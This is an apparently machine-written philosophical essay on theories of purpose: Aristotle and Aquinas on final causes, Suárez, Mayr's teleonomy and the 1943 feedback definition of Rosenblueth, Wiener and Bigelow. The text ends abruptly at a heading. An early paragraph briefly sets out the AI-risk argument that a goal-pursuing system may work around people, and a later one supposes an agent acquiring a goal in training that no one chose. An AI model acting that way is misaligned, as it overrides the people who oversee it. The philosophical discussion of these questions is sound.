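# Feedback, teleonomy and final causality: three accounts of purpose, and what they say about goal-directed AI

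## Purpose, cause and mechanism: the terms of the dispute

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends or purposes, as when we say that the heart beats to move the blood or that a bird flies south to escape the winter. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, traces the word to a treatise that the philosopher Christian Wolff published in 1728, though the practice is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the prevailing view is that evolutionary biology, genetics and medicine cannot do without notions of function and purpose. The disagreement is over what makes such a statement true.

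One answer is that ends are causes in their own right, called final causes. Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) took this view from Aristotle, and his followers, the Thomists, still defend it. Two twentieth-century accounts are mechanistic, meaning that they try to explain purposive behaviour by the parts, signals and history of a system, without final causes. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) identified purposive behaviour with behaviour under negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a target state produces an action that reduces the gap. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) traced the purposiveness of organisms to programs in their genes, and reserved the word "teleonomic" for systems that operate by a program.

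The question now has a practical side, because arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence concern systems with goals. The argument is that a system that competently pursues some outcome will tend to work around whatever stands in its way, including people. This could still hold even if some readers are right to doubt that a machine can have a goal in any sense worth the name. A machine could have goals in the sense that a risk argument requires and lack them in the sense that Aquinas had in mind, or (less obviously) the other way round. To tell which is the case, we have to distinguish the senses, several of which go back to a list that Aristotle drew up.

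### Aristotle's four causes

Four kinds of cause can explain why a loaf of bread exists and why it is the way it is. Its material cause is the flour, water and yeast it consists of. Its formal cause is the structure that makes it bread and not dough. The efficient cause, or agent, is what brings a change about, in this case the baker who kneaded and baked the loaf. (In scholastic writing "agent" covers fire and acids as well as persons, so the word implies no mind.) The final cause, or end, is that for the sake of which something acts or happens, in this case feeding someone.

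Only the baker's work looks like a cause in the modern sense of something like a push. Aristotle's term is wider and covers whatever answers the question "why?", although some "why?" questions ask for something other than a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* gives the letters A and B as his material cause of the syllable BA, though they don't push anything. Von Glasersfeld says most scholars would find "explanatory factor" or "principle" a better translation than "cause", which came in with the Latin versions. The four causes are still more than four ways of talking, since Aristotle thinks we can explain one thing by another only because some parts of the world really account for others.

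Causes of different kinds do not compete, and two things can even cause each other. Aristotle remarks in the *Physics* that hard work causes fitness and fitness causes hard work. This is not circular, because work is the origin of the change that produces fitness, while fitness is the end, or what the work is for.

Aristotle reserves the word "end" for the best of the things that come last, so not every last stage is an end. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, similarly distinguishes a goal from a mere endpoint, and complains that philosophers have used the Greek word *telos* for both. A rainstorm has an endpoint, for example, but rain does not fall in order to stop.

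Aristotle also thinks a process can have an end without anyone having that end in mind. He names the art of bronze-casting, rather than the sculptor, as the efficient cause of a bronze statue. The mould and the pouring of the metal are for the sake of the statue, whatever the particular sculptor believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Aristotle, he chose this example of a cause deliberately, because it gives him a model of purposive process, free of beliefs and desires, that he can apply to nature. Some readers think the model is still psychological, and they have a point, because the art of casting exists only in people who have beliefs and desires.

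Aristotle's best-known argument that nature has ends concerns teeth. He imagines an opponent who asks why teeth should be any different from rain. Rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water, not in order to feed the corn or spoil the harvest. Perhaps, the opponent suggests, the front teeth come up sharp and the back teeth broad by material necessity alone, and the animals in which this happens survive while the others die. Aristotle replies that teeth regularly come up this way and regularly suit what the animal needs, and that coincidence does not explain a regular match. He concludes that teeth grow as they do for biting and chewing.

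This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, as the same entry points out, so a better explanation could undo it. Von Glasersfeld finds all the essentials of natural selection in the opponent's speech. That seems slightly generous, since the opponent doesn't explain why the survivors' offspring should have the same teeth. Darwin's theory adds inheritance, and so does explain the regular match. Darwin's contemporaries already disagreed about whether this removed ends from biology or showed how organisms come to have them.

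### Intrinsic and extrinsic ends

An intrinsic end is one that a thing tends to by its own nature, while an extrinsic end is one that it serves because something else directs it there. An acorn has an intrinsic end, since it grows into an oak without anyone's help. An arrow's end is extrinsic: it flies to the target because an archer aimed it, and nothing in its wood and feathers favours that target over another. One thing can have both kinds of end. A horse, for example, keeps itself alive and also pulls a cart.

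In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman shapes the world after eternal models, so living things are in effect artefacts and the good they aim at lies outside them. Aristotle instead puts both the source of an organism's development and its goal inside the organism.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching a goal is part of how it performs. They refuse the description to a clock, which can run properly without reaching any final condition, and to a gun, which anyone can fire at random. "Intrinsically purposeful" in this 1943 sense describes behaviour and does not settle whether a machine has an intrinsic end. People build machines and set them to work, so one would expect a machine's ends to be extrinsic, and that could be true even of a machine that steers itself. If an archer shot a self-steering arrow, the goal could still be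 the archer's.

### How final causes lost their credit

Until the seventeenth century, European medicine largely followed the Greek physician Galen, who held that one understands a part of the body only by knowing what it does for the whole animal. The founders of the new science stopped seeking this kind of explanation more than they refuted it. Francis Bacon assigned material and efficient causes to physics, and formal and final causes to metaphysics. In 1623 he compared final causes to virgins consecrated to God. Science-Education-Research's *final causes are like virgins consecrated to God* quotes Lucas John Mix, who thinks Bacon probably meant this respectfully, as saying that final causes have the highest worth as abstract knowledge but bear no practical fruit. Later biologists, including Darwin and T. H. Huxley, turned the comparison into a dismissal by speaking of "barren virgins".

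Descartes had a different reason. He argued that God's nature is immense and the human mind is weak, so it is rash to suppose that we can discover God's ends, and the search for ends is useless in physics. This argument treats the ends of natural things as God's intentions for them, so it has little force against an Aristotelian who thinks we find out what teeth are for by looking at the teeth and at what the animal eats. Descartes's conclusion is about what we can know, much as Bacon's was about what is useful, and it does not deny that things have ends.

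Scientific practice moved in the same direction, though less clearly. William Harvey's book on the heart established how the blood moves but did not claim to have found the final cause of its circulation. Hobbes and Descartes saw in it a turn away from Aristotle, while Robert Boyle thought it showed that mechanical and purposive explanations were compatible. On von Glasersfeld's account, the success of Galileo's and Newton's mechanics persuaded people that science needs only efficient causes. That success is a reason to prefer questions about efficient causes, but it does not show that questions about purpose have no answers. Bertrand Russell, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, made roughly this point in 1946. He could not see how anyone could have known in advance which question science ought to ask, but he thought experience had shown that only the mechanistic one leads to scientific knowledge.

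### The standing complaints

By the twentieth century this preference had developed into specific objections to teleology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biology takes four from Mayr: teleology posits a special life-force, requires backward causation, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none. The entry adds a fifth, that teleology is untestable. The conflict with mechanism is supposed to follow from the life-force and the backward causation, and the life-force and the untestability are both failures to explain. That leaves three objections: backward causation, the mistaken attribution of minds, and the failure to explain.

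If someone walks for the sake of health, the health comes after the walk, so it would have to act backwards in time to cause the walk. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite wrote that an ordinary causal explanation cites something earlier than the event or simultaneous with it, while a teleological one may cite a goal still in the future (quoted in Mayr 1988; reproduced in Junger 1993, *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*). The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel called the belief that future events bring themselves about "a species of superstition". Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that this objection, more than any other, had discredited teleology. A harder version of it concerns ends that never arrive. If the walker falls ill and dies, the health he walked for never comes about, so it cannot have caused the walk.

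Von Glasersfeld has a good reply for the case of the walker. She walks because she already believes, from past experience, that walking brings health. That belief precedes the walk and exists whether or not the health ever comes. But the reply puts the end in a mind, which leaves it open to the complaint that final causes need a mind in nature. Teeth have no beliefs, so anyone who answers the first complaint in von Glasersfeld's way and holds that teeth grow for the sake of chewing must find someone who intends them for chewing. Aquinas accepts this consequence and identifies that someone as God, but most biologists would like to avoid it.

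The remaining complaint is that ends explain nothing. Mayr made it against the vitalists, who held that physics and chemistry could not account for life and added a further factor, such as Hans Driesch's "entelechy" or Henri Bergson's "*élan vital*". Mayr objected that naming an unknown factor does not explain anything. Von Glasersfeld adds that a directing force with no model of how it works could be given as the answer to almost any question. The complaint is a serious problem for anyone who treats the end as an additional force alongside the physical ones. It is weaker against Aristotle, who grants that the teeth grow only if the right material processes take place, and who never offered the end as a substitute for those processes. A critic of Aristotle has to ask instead what is left for the end to explain once someone has described them all.

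Rosenblueth and colleagues and Mayr both wanted to keep the concept of purpose while avoiding these complaints. The 1943 paper sets causality aside and considers only behaviour. Signals from the target correct the torpedo's course as it travels, so its behaviour requires neither a cause in the future nor a mind. Mayr replaces the future goal with a program, which exists before the behaviour and can cause it in the ordinary way. He attributes the complaint about future goals to critics who lacked the concept of a program. He was also unwilling to give up purposive language. In *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974), he reports that many biologists think purposive statements express something important that is lost when they are paraphrased without such language. In 1992 he insisted that no explanation in biology since Darwin is complete until someone has asked and answered "why?".

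This last point is open to doubt. Mayr himself observed in 1961 that "why?" can mean "what for?" or "how come?", and said that the evolutionary biologist means "how come?". An Aristotelian may reply that Mayr is using the same word to ask a different question.

### Three cases and five questions

Three cases are useful for testing the accounts against one another. The first is a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship by correcting its own error. The second is the warbler at Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire, which set off south on the night of 25 August, after the days had shortened and a cold air mass had passed over. It eats insects and would have starved if it had stayed. The third is a trained AI agent, a system that acts over many steps to do something such as repair a piece of software. It acts under a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, which training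 produced and no programmer wrote out.

Mayr thought that an animal's purposive action, insofar as it rests on the genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than the action of a suitably programmed computer. He had in mind the computers of 1961, which ran programs that people had written, so the comparison may not apply to a policy learned through training.

An account of purpose can explain one of these cases well and another badly, and it can capture only part of what people mean by an end. Five questions show how the accounts differ.

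1. Does the end itself explain anything? Perhaps the signals, the program or the training do all the explaining, and "the end" is only a name for where they lead. A Thomist has to say what the name leaves out.

2. Does the end belong to the thing? The sinking of the ship may be the torpedo's end, or it may be only the navy's. The warbler has no owner, which makes its case look easier. The AI agent has a developer and a user, and it may also have picked up in training a goal that neither of them chose.

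3. Is cognition required? If only a thing that can represent an outcome can have it as an end, then teeth and acorns have none, unless some other mind supplies it. If cognition is unnecessary, one needs another way to tell a falling stone from a homing torpedo.

4. Can the thing fail to reach its end and still have it? A torpedo can miss, and a warbler can die in a storm over the sea. An account that equates the end with whatever state the system in fact arrives at leaves no room for failure. Philosophers of biology face the same choice over functions. Most want to say that a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood and performs it badly; for Robert Cummins, who analyses functions by what a part contributes to the capacities of the whole, a heart too damaged to sustain the circulation simply lacks that function.

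5. Is the end a good for the thing? Aristotle builds goodness into the idea of an end, and the warbler fits, since it is better off in the south. The torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds. As for the AI agent, it is unclear whether anything is good or bad for it at all, and an account that requires an end to be good for its owner might on that ground deny it a goal that it pursues very effectively.

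## How an end can be a cause, according to Aquinas

Aquinas thinks that the end comes first among the four causes, although it is usually the last to exist. He explains how both can be true in *The four causes*, a chapter of his short treatise *On the Principles of Nature*, and in the chapter after it. Bronze can become a statue, but it cannot make itself into one. The form of the statue cannot make the bronze into a statue either, because that form does not exist until the statue does. So there has to be an agent, such as a sculptor. Aquinas adds that an agent acts only by intending something, which is the end.

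Aquinas uses the word "intend" for things without minds as well as for people. A person has to know her end because she could act in several ways and must settle on one, whereas fire can only heat and so has nothing to settle. Aquinas borrows an example from the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who observed that a harpist does not deliberate over each stroke of the strings, and would play badly if he did. Aquinas argues that if even a person can intend something without deliberating, so can a natural agent such as fire, which intends an end simply by having a natural inclination towards it. But the harpist knows what he is playing, so the example leaves open whether something with no mind can intend anything. To show that it can, Aquinas relies on defining a natural agent's intention as a natural inclination.

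Aquinas holds that the agent causes the end to exist, while the end causes the agent to be a cause. A doctor brings about health by treating a patient, but he does not make health the end of the treatment. Health is why he acts as a doctor, though it does not make him one. Aquinas extends this to the other two causes, matter and form, because he thinks matter receives a form only for the sake of an end. He therefore calls the end the "cause of causes". He also distinguishes priority in time from priority in completeness. A boy comes before the man in time, but the man is prior in completeness. The end is prior to the agent in this second sense, even though it comes later in time, because the action is unfinished without it.

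In the same chapter, Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of necessity. Animals must die because of the materials they are made of, and he calls this necessity absolute. Conception is necessary only if a human being is to be born, and he calls this conditional necessity the necessity of the end. It suggests a reply to critics who ask what an end can explain once all the material processes have been described. The processes explain why the result followed, and the end explains why the result required those processes. But this reply is incomplete, because a landslide also requires loose earth on a slope, and we don't think the earth is there for the sake of the landslide. Aquinas needs a separate argument that natural things have ends.

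### The argument from determinate effects

He gives that argument briefly in *Man's Ultimate End*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, and at greater length in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*. Combined, the two versions go roughly as follows.

1. Nothing that is merely able to change brings about its own change, so every change needs an agent.
2. An agent that was indifferent between all possible effects would not do one thing rather than another, and so would do nothing.
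3. Agents do act, and each kind has its own effect. Heat warms things, for example, and cold cools them.
4. So each agent must tend towards some definite effect.
5. The effect towards which an agent tends is its end.

It follows that every agent acts for an end, whether or not it has a mind. A rational being tends toward its end by an act of will, while other things do so by a natural inclination, which Aquinas calls natural appetite.

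The second step is open to doubt, because some unstable atoms can decay in either of two ways, and on the usual understanding of quantum physics nothing determines beforehand which it will be. A Thomist can answer that such an atom is still far from indifferent, because it has a fixed range of outcomes with fixed odds. This seems right, but it means that the atom tends towards a range of effects rather than a single one, and it is not obvious that a range can be an end.

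Aquinas also argues in the same chapter that an agent could never begin to act if it sought each thing only for the sake of another, without limit, because nothing moves toward what it cannot reach. So there must be something beyond which the agent seeks nothing more, as a physician does nothing further once the patient is healthy. The argument works reasonably well for physicians, but it assumes what it should prove when applied to fire, because someone who doubts that fire has an end also doubts that fire seeks anything.

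### An end, or only a regularity?

Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step. Aquinas has shown that fire regularly heats, but it seems to be a further claim that fire heats for the sake of anything. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez states this objection clearly in *De causa finali in communi*, one of his *Metaphysical Disputations* (1597). According to the objection, a stone has a definite natural inclination downwards, but the place below it is only the terminus, the point where the motion stops, and does not cause the motion. Natural things with definite termini do not act at random, so there seems to be no need yet for another kind of cause.

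In a note to *That every Agent acts to some End*, his translation of Aquinas's chapter, Joseph Rickaby raises the same problem by asking what the end of a snowflake's path could be. He suspects Aquinas would have said that it falls to reach the proper place of water, which is below air and above earth. Rickaby prefers the answer he finds in the chapter, that every agent tends to some definite effect. This answer doesn't depend on obsolete physics, but if an end is only a definite effect, then wet ground is the end of rain in the same sense that chewing is the end of teeth, and we can no longer distinguish a goal from a mere endpoint.

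Martin (2004), in *Aristotle and Aquinas on the Teleology of Parts and Wholes*, reports a reply by the philosopher Peter Geach. Geach thinks we must mention the tendencies of agents to explain how one thing brings about another, and that we cannot say what a tendency is without saying what it is a tendency towards. So wherever there is an efficient cause there is also a final cause. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water, so its solubility is not just a regularity in what happens, and we can't describe it without mentioning dissolving. The New Catholic Encyclopedia's *Final Causality* argues similarly that an effect would not keep recurring unless something in the agent determined it in advance, and that this must be either the agent's nature or its intelligence.

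Critics can accept the tendencies and still reject the conclusion. According to the same encyclopedia, the followers of the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham held that "final cause" is just a name for the efficient cause considered as producing its effect. On that view, a description of salt has to mention dissolving, but this does not make dissolving a second cause. In *The Metaphysics of Providence* (1999), Norman Kretzmann asks more generally why we should think that absolutely all things have ends. Even Thomists disagree about how to show that they do. Some try to derive the principle solely from the concept of being, which, according to the encyclopedia, invites the charge of playing with words.

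The argument seems to establish that agents have a direction. This counts against the view that nature consists only of regularities, though anyone who holds that view will probably reject tendencies from the start. The argument does not establish that an agent acts for its effect in the sense in which a doctor acts for health.

### Why every end is a good

In the next chapter of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that whatever acts for an end acts for a good, so an end is more than a direction. An agent tends only towards what suits it in some way, and what suits a thing is good for it. He also defines the good as that in which appetite comes to rest. Finally, he observes that actions generally bring something into existence or preserve it, which he counts as good in itself.

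Aquinas uses "good" here to mean something closer to completion than to welfare. Fire that spreads has fully done what fire does, and he can call that a good without supposing that fire has any welfare. The argument's weak point is the move from what a thing "tends towards" to what "suits" it. A thing's effects show what it tends to do, but if they are also the only evidence of what suits it, every effect automatically counts as a good.

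Aquinas does offer independent evidence from living things. Leaves grow where they protect the fruit, and an animal's organs are arranged in ways that protect the animal. Because such arrangements occur regularly, he concludes that nature tends towards what is better, much as Aristotle does in his argument about teeth. We can tell that a plant is better off with its fruit protected without first assuming that its leaves have an end. But it is hard to find comparable evidence for fire or falling stones.

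Aquinas treats bad results as side effects. In the physics he accepted, when air turns into fire, the change tends towards fire, though it also destroys the air. A man who eats poison because he thinks it is honey intends to eat honey. Agents therefore often bring about evils, but none tends towards an evil as such.

The good an agent acts for need not be its own. A doctor acts for the patient's health, and Aquinas says that whatever works on external matter aims at some perfection in the thing it works on. *Aquinas and Aristotle's Teleology* (Oliver, 2013) traces this idea to Aristotle's distinction between the aim of an action and its beneficiary. Medicine, for example, aims at health and benefits the patient. An action can also serve a species at the expense of an individual. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, but Aquinas counts the preservation of the species as a good, so he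 would readily find an end in its spawning.

### How something not yet real can move an agent

The problem that did most to discredit final causes was how a cause could come after its effect. Spinoza complained in the seventeenth century that the doctrine of ends turns nature upside down, because it treats what is really an effect as a cause. Pasnau quotes him in *Intentionality and Final Causes* and remarks that the attack was hardly original, since later medieval philosophers had already debated the problem.

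In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas considers the objection that an end cannot be a cause, because a cause comes first and an end comes last. He replies that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and that it is a cause only in the second respect.

This is much the same reply as von Glasersfeld's about the walker, and it works only for beings that think. For natural agents that don't think, Aquinas appeals to form. He says the likeness of the result exists in them beforehand, as it does in the mind of a thinking agent. Fire produces fire and an olive tree produces another olive tree because each already has the form it passes on. The form gives the agent an inclination, which exists before the result does. The encyclopedia accordingly says that a final cause may exist beforehand only as a tendency in the efficient cause.

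Animals fall between these two cases. They perceive what they go after, so their ends are in a sense present to them, but Aquinas denies that they understand what an end is. On this account, a migrating warbler responds to something it perceives and follows a natural inclination, without understanding that flying south will keep it alive.

Nothing in Aquinas's account acts backwards in time, so Spinoza's complaint does not apply to it. The first of two remaining difficulties is that the examples suit the theory. Fire and olives resemble what they produce, but an acid that dissolves a metal does not obviously contain a likeness of the dissolved metal. A Thomist would have to say that the effect is present in the acid's power to dissolve the metal, and then "likeness" means little more than the cause's ability to produce the effect.

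The other difficulty is that the answer may make the end redundant as a cause. If the inclination is already in the olive tree and accounts for what the tree does, the explanation doesn't seem to need the future olive. Aquinas would reply that an inclination is always towards something, so an account that omits the end omits the inclination too. The dispute is then still about whether an agent's direction needs a distinct kind of cause.

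### Suárez on "metaphorical motion"

Suárez pursues the question of how an end can be a cause further than Aquinas does. According to *Suárez on the Influx or Causality of the Final Cause* (2025), he holds that every cause must give being to something else. The end is a hard case because it seems to have no being to give. Before the end exists, there is nothing to act, and once it exists, the agent has already finished.

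Aquinas starts with people, since we know from our own experience what it is to pursue an end. An end can move us even when it exists only in our understanding, because the will responds to what the understanding presents as good. Suárez follows a long tradition in calling this a metaphorical motion, since the end attracts the will rather than pushing it. In *De fine hominis disp. 1, sect. 3* (translated 2011), he identifies an end's goodness as the power by which it causes.

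Suárez holds that the end's motion is real, and that we call it metaphorical because it is not the kind that an efficient cause produces. He is answering the objection that a metaphorical cause may cause nothing, just as a metaphorical push does not move a cart. His evidence is that real choices come from this motion. He grants that the will has a natural inclination towards its objects, but says the inclination cannot operate until an end is present to the mind and works along with it. *Motio Metaphorica* (2025) connects the problem with a growing tendency to model all causes on efficient ones. In that context, Suárez is defending the end as a different sort of cause, although he still has to say what it gives to its effect. Several scholars find his account unsatisfactory, but *Suárez on the Influx* defends him by arguing that they overlook his identification of a cause's influx, or giving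 of being, with its causality.

This defence does not cover natural agents such as fire, which understands nothing and so cannot be attracted by any good. Suárez accepts this. He says that the actions of natural agents, considered as coming from those agents alone, involve no final causality in the proper sense, but only a relation to a definite terminus. The actions are still effects of a final cause because they also come from God, who does intend an end. For Suárez, it is therefore more accurate to say that God directs natural agents towards an end than that they act for one.

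So for stones and fire Suárez concedes most of the objection he had raised about the terminus. He then considers the objection that adding God is unnecessary. If, *per impossibile*, God left natural agents to themselves, stones would still fall and fire would still produce fire, through natural necessity rather than final causality. Suárez replies that nature would then be tending towards an end in perfect order with nobody directing it, which he considers absurd. This reply persuades only someone who already thinks that order requires a director.

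Suárez adds examples of motions that he thinks no particular nature can explain, such as water rising to fill a vacuum, which he supposes it does for the good of the whole universe. Less than fifty years after he published the *Disputations*, Evangelista Torricelli explained the same effect by the weight of the air. The mistake shows the risk of inferring an end from a gap in what physics can explain, though it does not refute Suárez's general position.

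Suárez gives ends a larger role in the behavior of animals than in that of stones. A swallow collects straw in a way that suits its nest, and he accepts that the good it perceives really attracts it. He counts this as an imperfect kind of final causality, because the swallow cannot compare means with ends or want a thing as worth having for its own sake.

### The Fifth Way

Aquinas uses ends in nature as evidence that God exists. The last of the five proofs in his *Summa Theologiae* goes roughly like this in Martin's translation:

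1. Some things that have no knowledge nevertheless act for the sake of an end.
2. We can see this because they always or mostly act in the same way and achieve what is best, so they reach their end by a tendency and not by chance.
3. Things without knowledge do not tend towards an end unless something with knowledge and understanding directs them, as an archer directs an arrow.
4. Therefore some being with understanding directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

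Under the second premise, the things in question must achieve what is best as well as produce a definite effect. This makes it hard to say which things the argument covers. The organs of animals plainly achieve something good, but natural selection is a rival explanation of how they came to do so. Selection does not explain why fire heats, but it is not obvious that fire achieves what is best, except in the weak sense in which anything that completes its action does.

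The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Aquinas supports it in *Man's Ultimate End* by arguing that to order something towards an end, one must grasp what an end is, and only a rational being can do that. A critic may accept this but deny that a tendency needs anyone to order it. The example of the arrow doesn't settle this, because an arrow in a quiver has no tendency towards the target, whereas fire always seems to have its tendency to heat.

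Even if every natural thing has a director, they need not all have the same one. Martin tries to fill this gap by following Geach and reading the argument as one about the universe as a whole. On this reading, if parts of the world need explaining by their ends, so does the world. But Martin finds this step hard to accept. He thinks the unconscious ends we know of belong to parts within a whole, as an eye serves the good of an animal. Since the universe is not part of anything larger, he reasons, it can have a purpose only if someone consciously gives it one, and he doesn't see why it must have a purpose at all.

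He also reports a counterexample from one of his students, Stephen Peña. Suppose astronauts leave undetectable organisms on the Moon, which evolve over millions of years into something like an ant colony. Each kind of ant has a definite role and therefore an end. It would be rash to say that the life of the colony has an end beyond itself, but Aquinas seems committed to saying so. Martin thinks this is because Aristotle and Aquinas both assume that if a thing is for the sake of something that is itself for the sake of nothing, then the first thing is ultimately for nothing too. Without that assumption, the eye can be for seeing even if the universe isn't for anything.

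### Whether natural ends are intrinsic or borrowed

The archer analogy raises a problem for Thomists as well as for their critics. An arrow's end is extrinsic to it, so if natural things are to God as an arrow is to an archer, the ends of acorns and warblers seem to be extrinsic too. Aquinas encourages this reading when he says that all of non-rational nature is related to God as an instrument is to its user. Suárez comes close to adopting it, at least for things without perception.

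Other interpreters think Aquinas holds two principles together. According to Barnes (2012) in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, natures act through their own intrinsic principles towards definite ends, and things without cognition must also have a director outside them. Barnes thinks the natural order of ends sits within a larger order that comes from God. According to the encyclopedia, too, creatures have their own final causality, just as they have their own efficient causality. God gives them their being as things that really act.

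Oliver uses a distinction from Aristotle's physics between natural motion, which fulfils a form that a thing already has, and violent motion, which something outside imposes contrary to the thing's nature. An archer's shot is violent motion. In natural motion, the mover is whatever first gave the thing its form, much as a father is the source of his son's form. The son's nature is his own, though it comes from his father. If God directs an acorn by giving it the nature of an oak, the acorn's end can likewise come from God and still be intrinsic to it.

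This seems to be the better reading of Aquinas, who says in the same article that things without reason tend to their ends by a natural inclination. But it makes the Fifth Way harder to defend. If the inclination belongs to the acorn itself, it is less obvious why the acorn needs a director. If the acorn is instead closely similar to the arrow, it clearly needs a director, but there is then a clear sense in which its end belongs to someone else. A Thomist who wants both the intrinsic end and the proof has to argue that a thing can have a direction of its own by nature only if an intelligence gave it that nature, which the example of the arrow does not show.

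### Aquinas on the five questions

Aquinas says that the end itself helps explain an action, and that without an end no agent would act. His case is strongest for people, because the thought of an end moves them to act. For fire and acorns, the end explains the action only as the object of an inclination, and anyone who thinks the inclination is enough to explain the action will not see the end as a further cause.

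For Aquinas, a person's end belongs to her in the fullest sense because she directs herself to it by reason and will. An acorn has its end by nature, but it does not direct itself to that end, since it neither chose it nor knows of it.

For Aquinas, a thing can have an end without knowing it. He says that the target is the end of the arrow's motion as well as the archer's end, and he attributes ends even to lifeless things. A falling stone has an end, as an animal does, although it doesn't perceive where it is going. If the Fifth Way is sound, however, a thing without cognition can have an end only if some mind has arranged it.

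A thing can have an end and fail to reach it, and Aquinas uses such failures as evidence that ends exist. When a patient stays ill, we blame the physician and not a builder, because healing was the physician's end. We also find fault with nature when an animal is born deformed, so Aquinas concludes that nature had an end too. A sceptic may answer that the fault lies in our expectations. The argument is also weaker for inanimate things, since few people think that fire has gone wrong when it fails to light damp wood.

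*Is the end a good for the thing?* For Aquinas, every end is a good, though not always for the thing that has it. The end is often the thing's own completion or survival, as it is for the warbler, but a doctor's end is good for the patient, and an animal may act for the good of its species.

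## Purpose as negative feedback: the 1943 definition and its repairs

Aquinas works out a thing's end from its nature. In a 1943 paper, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed defining purpose by what a thing does, without reference to its nature. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, which had to forecast where a plane would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. The field that grew out of this idea is named after his book *Cybernetics* (1948), on control and communication in animals and machines.

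### A classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with a method they call behaviouristic. An observer records an object's inputs (outside events that change it) and outputs (changes it produces in its surroundings), then studies how the outputs depend on the inputs, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. They contrast this with a "functional" method, which studies the object's internal organisation. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, quotes a later remark by two of them that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. An observer who ignores structure can therefore put a torpedo and a cat in the same class.

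They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. This covers almost everything that happens, so they divide it further. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and otherwise passive. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, the goal is contact with the ship.

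Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers sometimes use "feedback" for any return of output to the input, including the positive kind that makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses the word only for the negative kind, and reserves "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake strikes at a frog without feedback, because the strike is over before an impulse could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

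An observer can often detect feedback from outside, so their method can use it even though it ignores internal structure. If someone moves a lamp after a light-seeking machine has set off towards it, the machine changes course, whereas a machine insensitive to light carries on to where the lamp was.

Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. What an animal can predict depends partly on its senses. Smell gives a bloodhound only spatial information, so it does not predict when it follows a trail. The paper suggests that humans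 may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach, but it offers no measurements.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that each division in their classification of behavior picks out one feature that interests them and lumps everything else together, and that other schemes are possible. They prefer theirs partly because it applies equally to machines and organisms.

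### Why the torpedo passes and the gun does not

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the claim that all machines are purposeful. If they were, its classification would be of little use. Its counterexamples are the clock, the gun and the roulette wheel, which is designed to behave without purpose. Somebody has a purpose in building or using each of these machines, but the machine's own behaviour is not purposeful.

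Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow exclude the gun because one can fire it at random. That reason is incomplete, since a sailor can also launch a homing torpedo at random. But the torpedo will turn towards a ship that comes within its range, and turn again if the ship does, whereas a bullet keeps to its course. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines like the torpedo.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", which fits badly with its own definition. If behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, then purpose seems to depend partly on the observer, but "intrinsically" suggests that the torpedo has its purpose however anyone interprets it. The paper concedes that the definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", and keeps the concept because it is useful. It is firmer still about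 people. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to her mouth and does not choose which muscles to contract, and the paper counts her purpose as a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Yet the paper's method requires the observer to ignore physiological facts.

Nahas thinks Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow inherited this kind of ambiguity from an American school he calls purposive behaviourism, whose members looked for purpose in what an organism does rather than in its head. Wiener had known several of these behaviourists at Harvard, though Nahas admits the evidence of direct influence is limited.

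"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also takes two positions on feedback. It first allows purposeful behaviour without it, then says that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feedback", because nothing can reach a goal unless some signal from the goal directs it at some time. Nahas reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that only starts the behaviour from signals that keep correcting it. This works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for another of the paper's examples, a machine that someone sets to hit a lamp although the machine is insensitive to light. Light from the lamp guides only the person aiming the machine, so the machine seems to be in the same position as the gun.

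On the most charitable reading, we may interpret behaviour as purposeful when feedback is really there, and the snake and the blind machine are borderline cases. This reading gives up part of the 1943 paper's classification but keeps the definition it ends with, on which behaviour is teleological when the difference between the present state and the final state controls it.

### How feedback succeeds and fails

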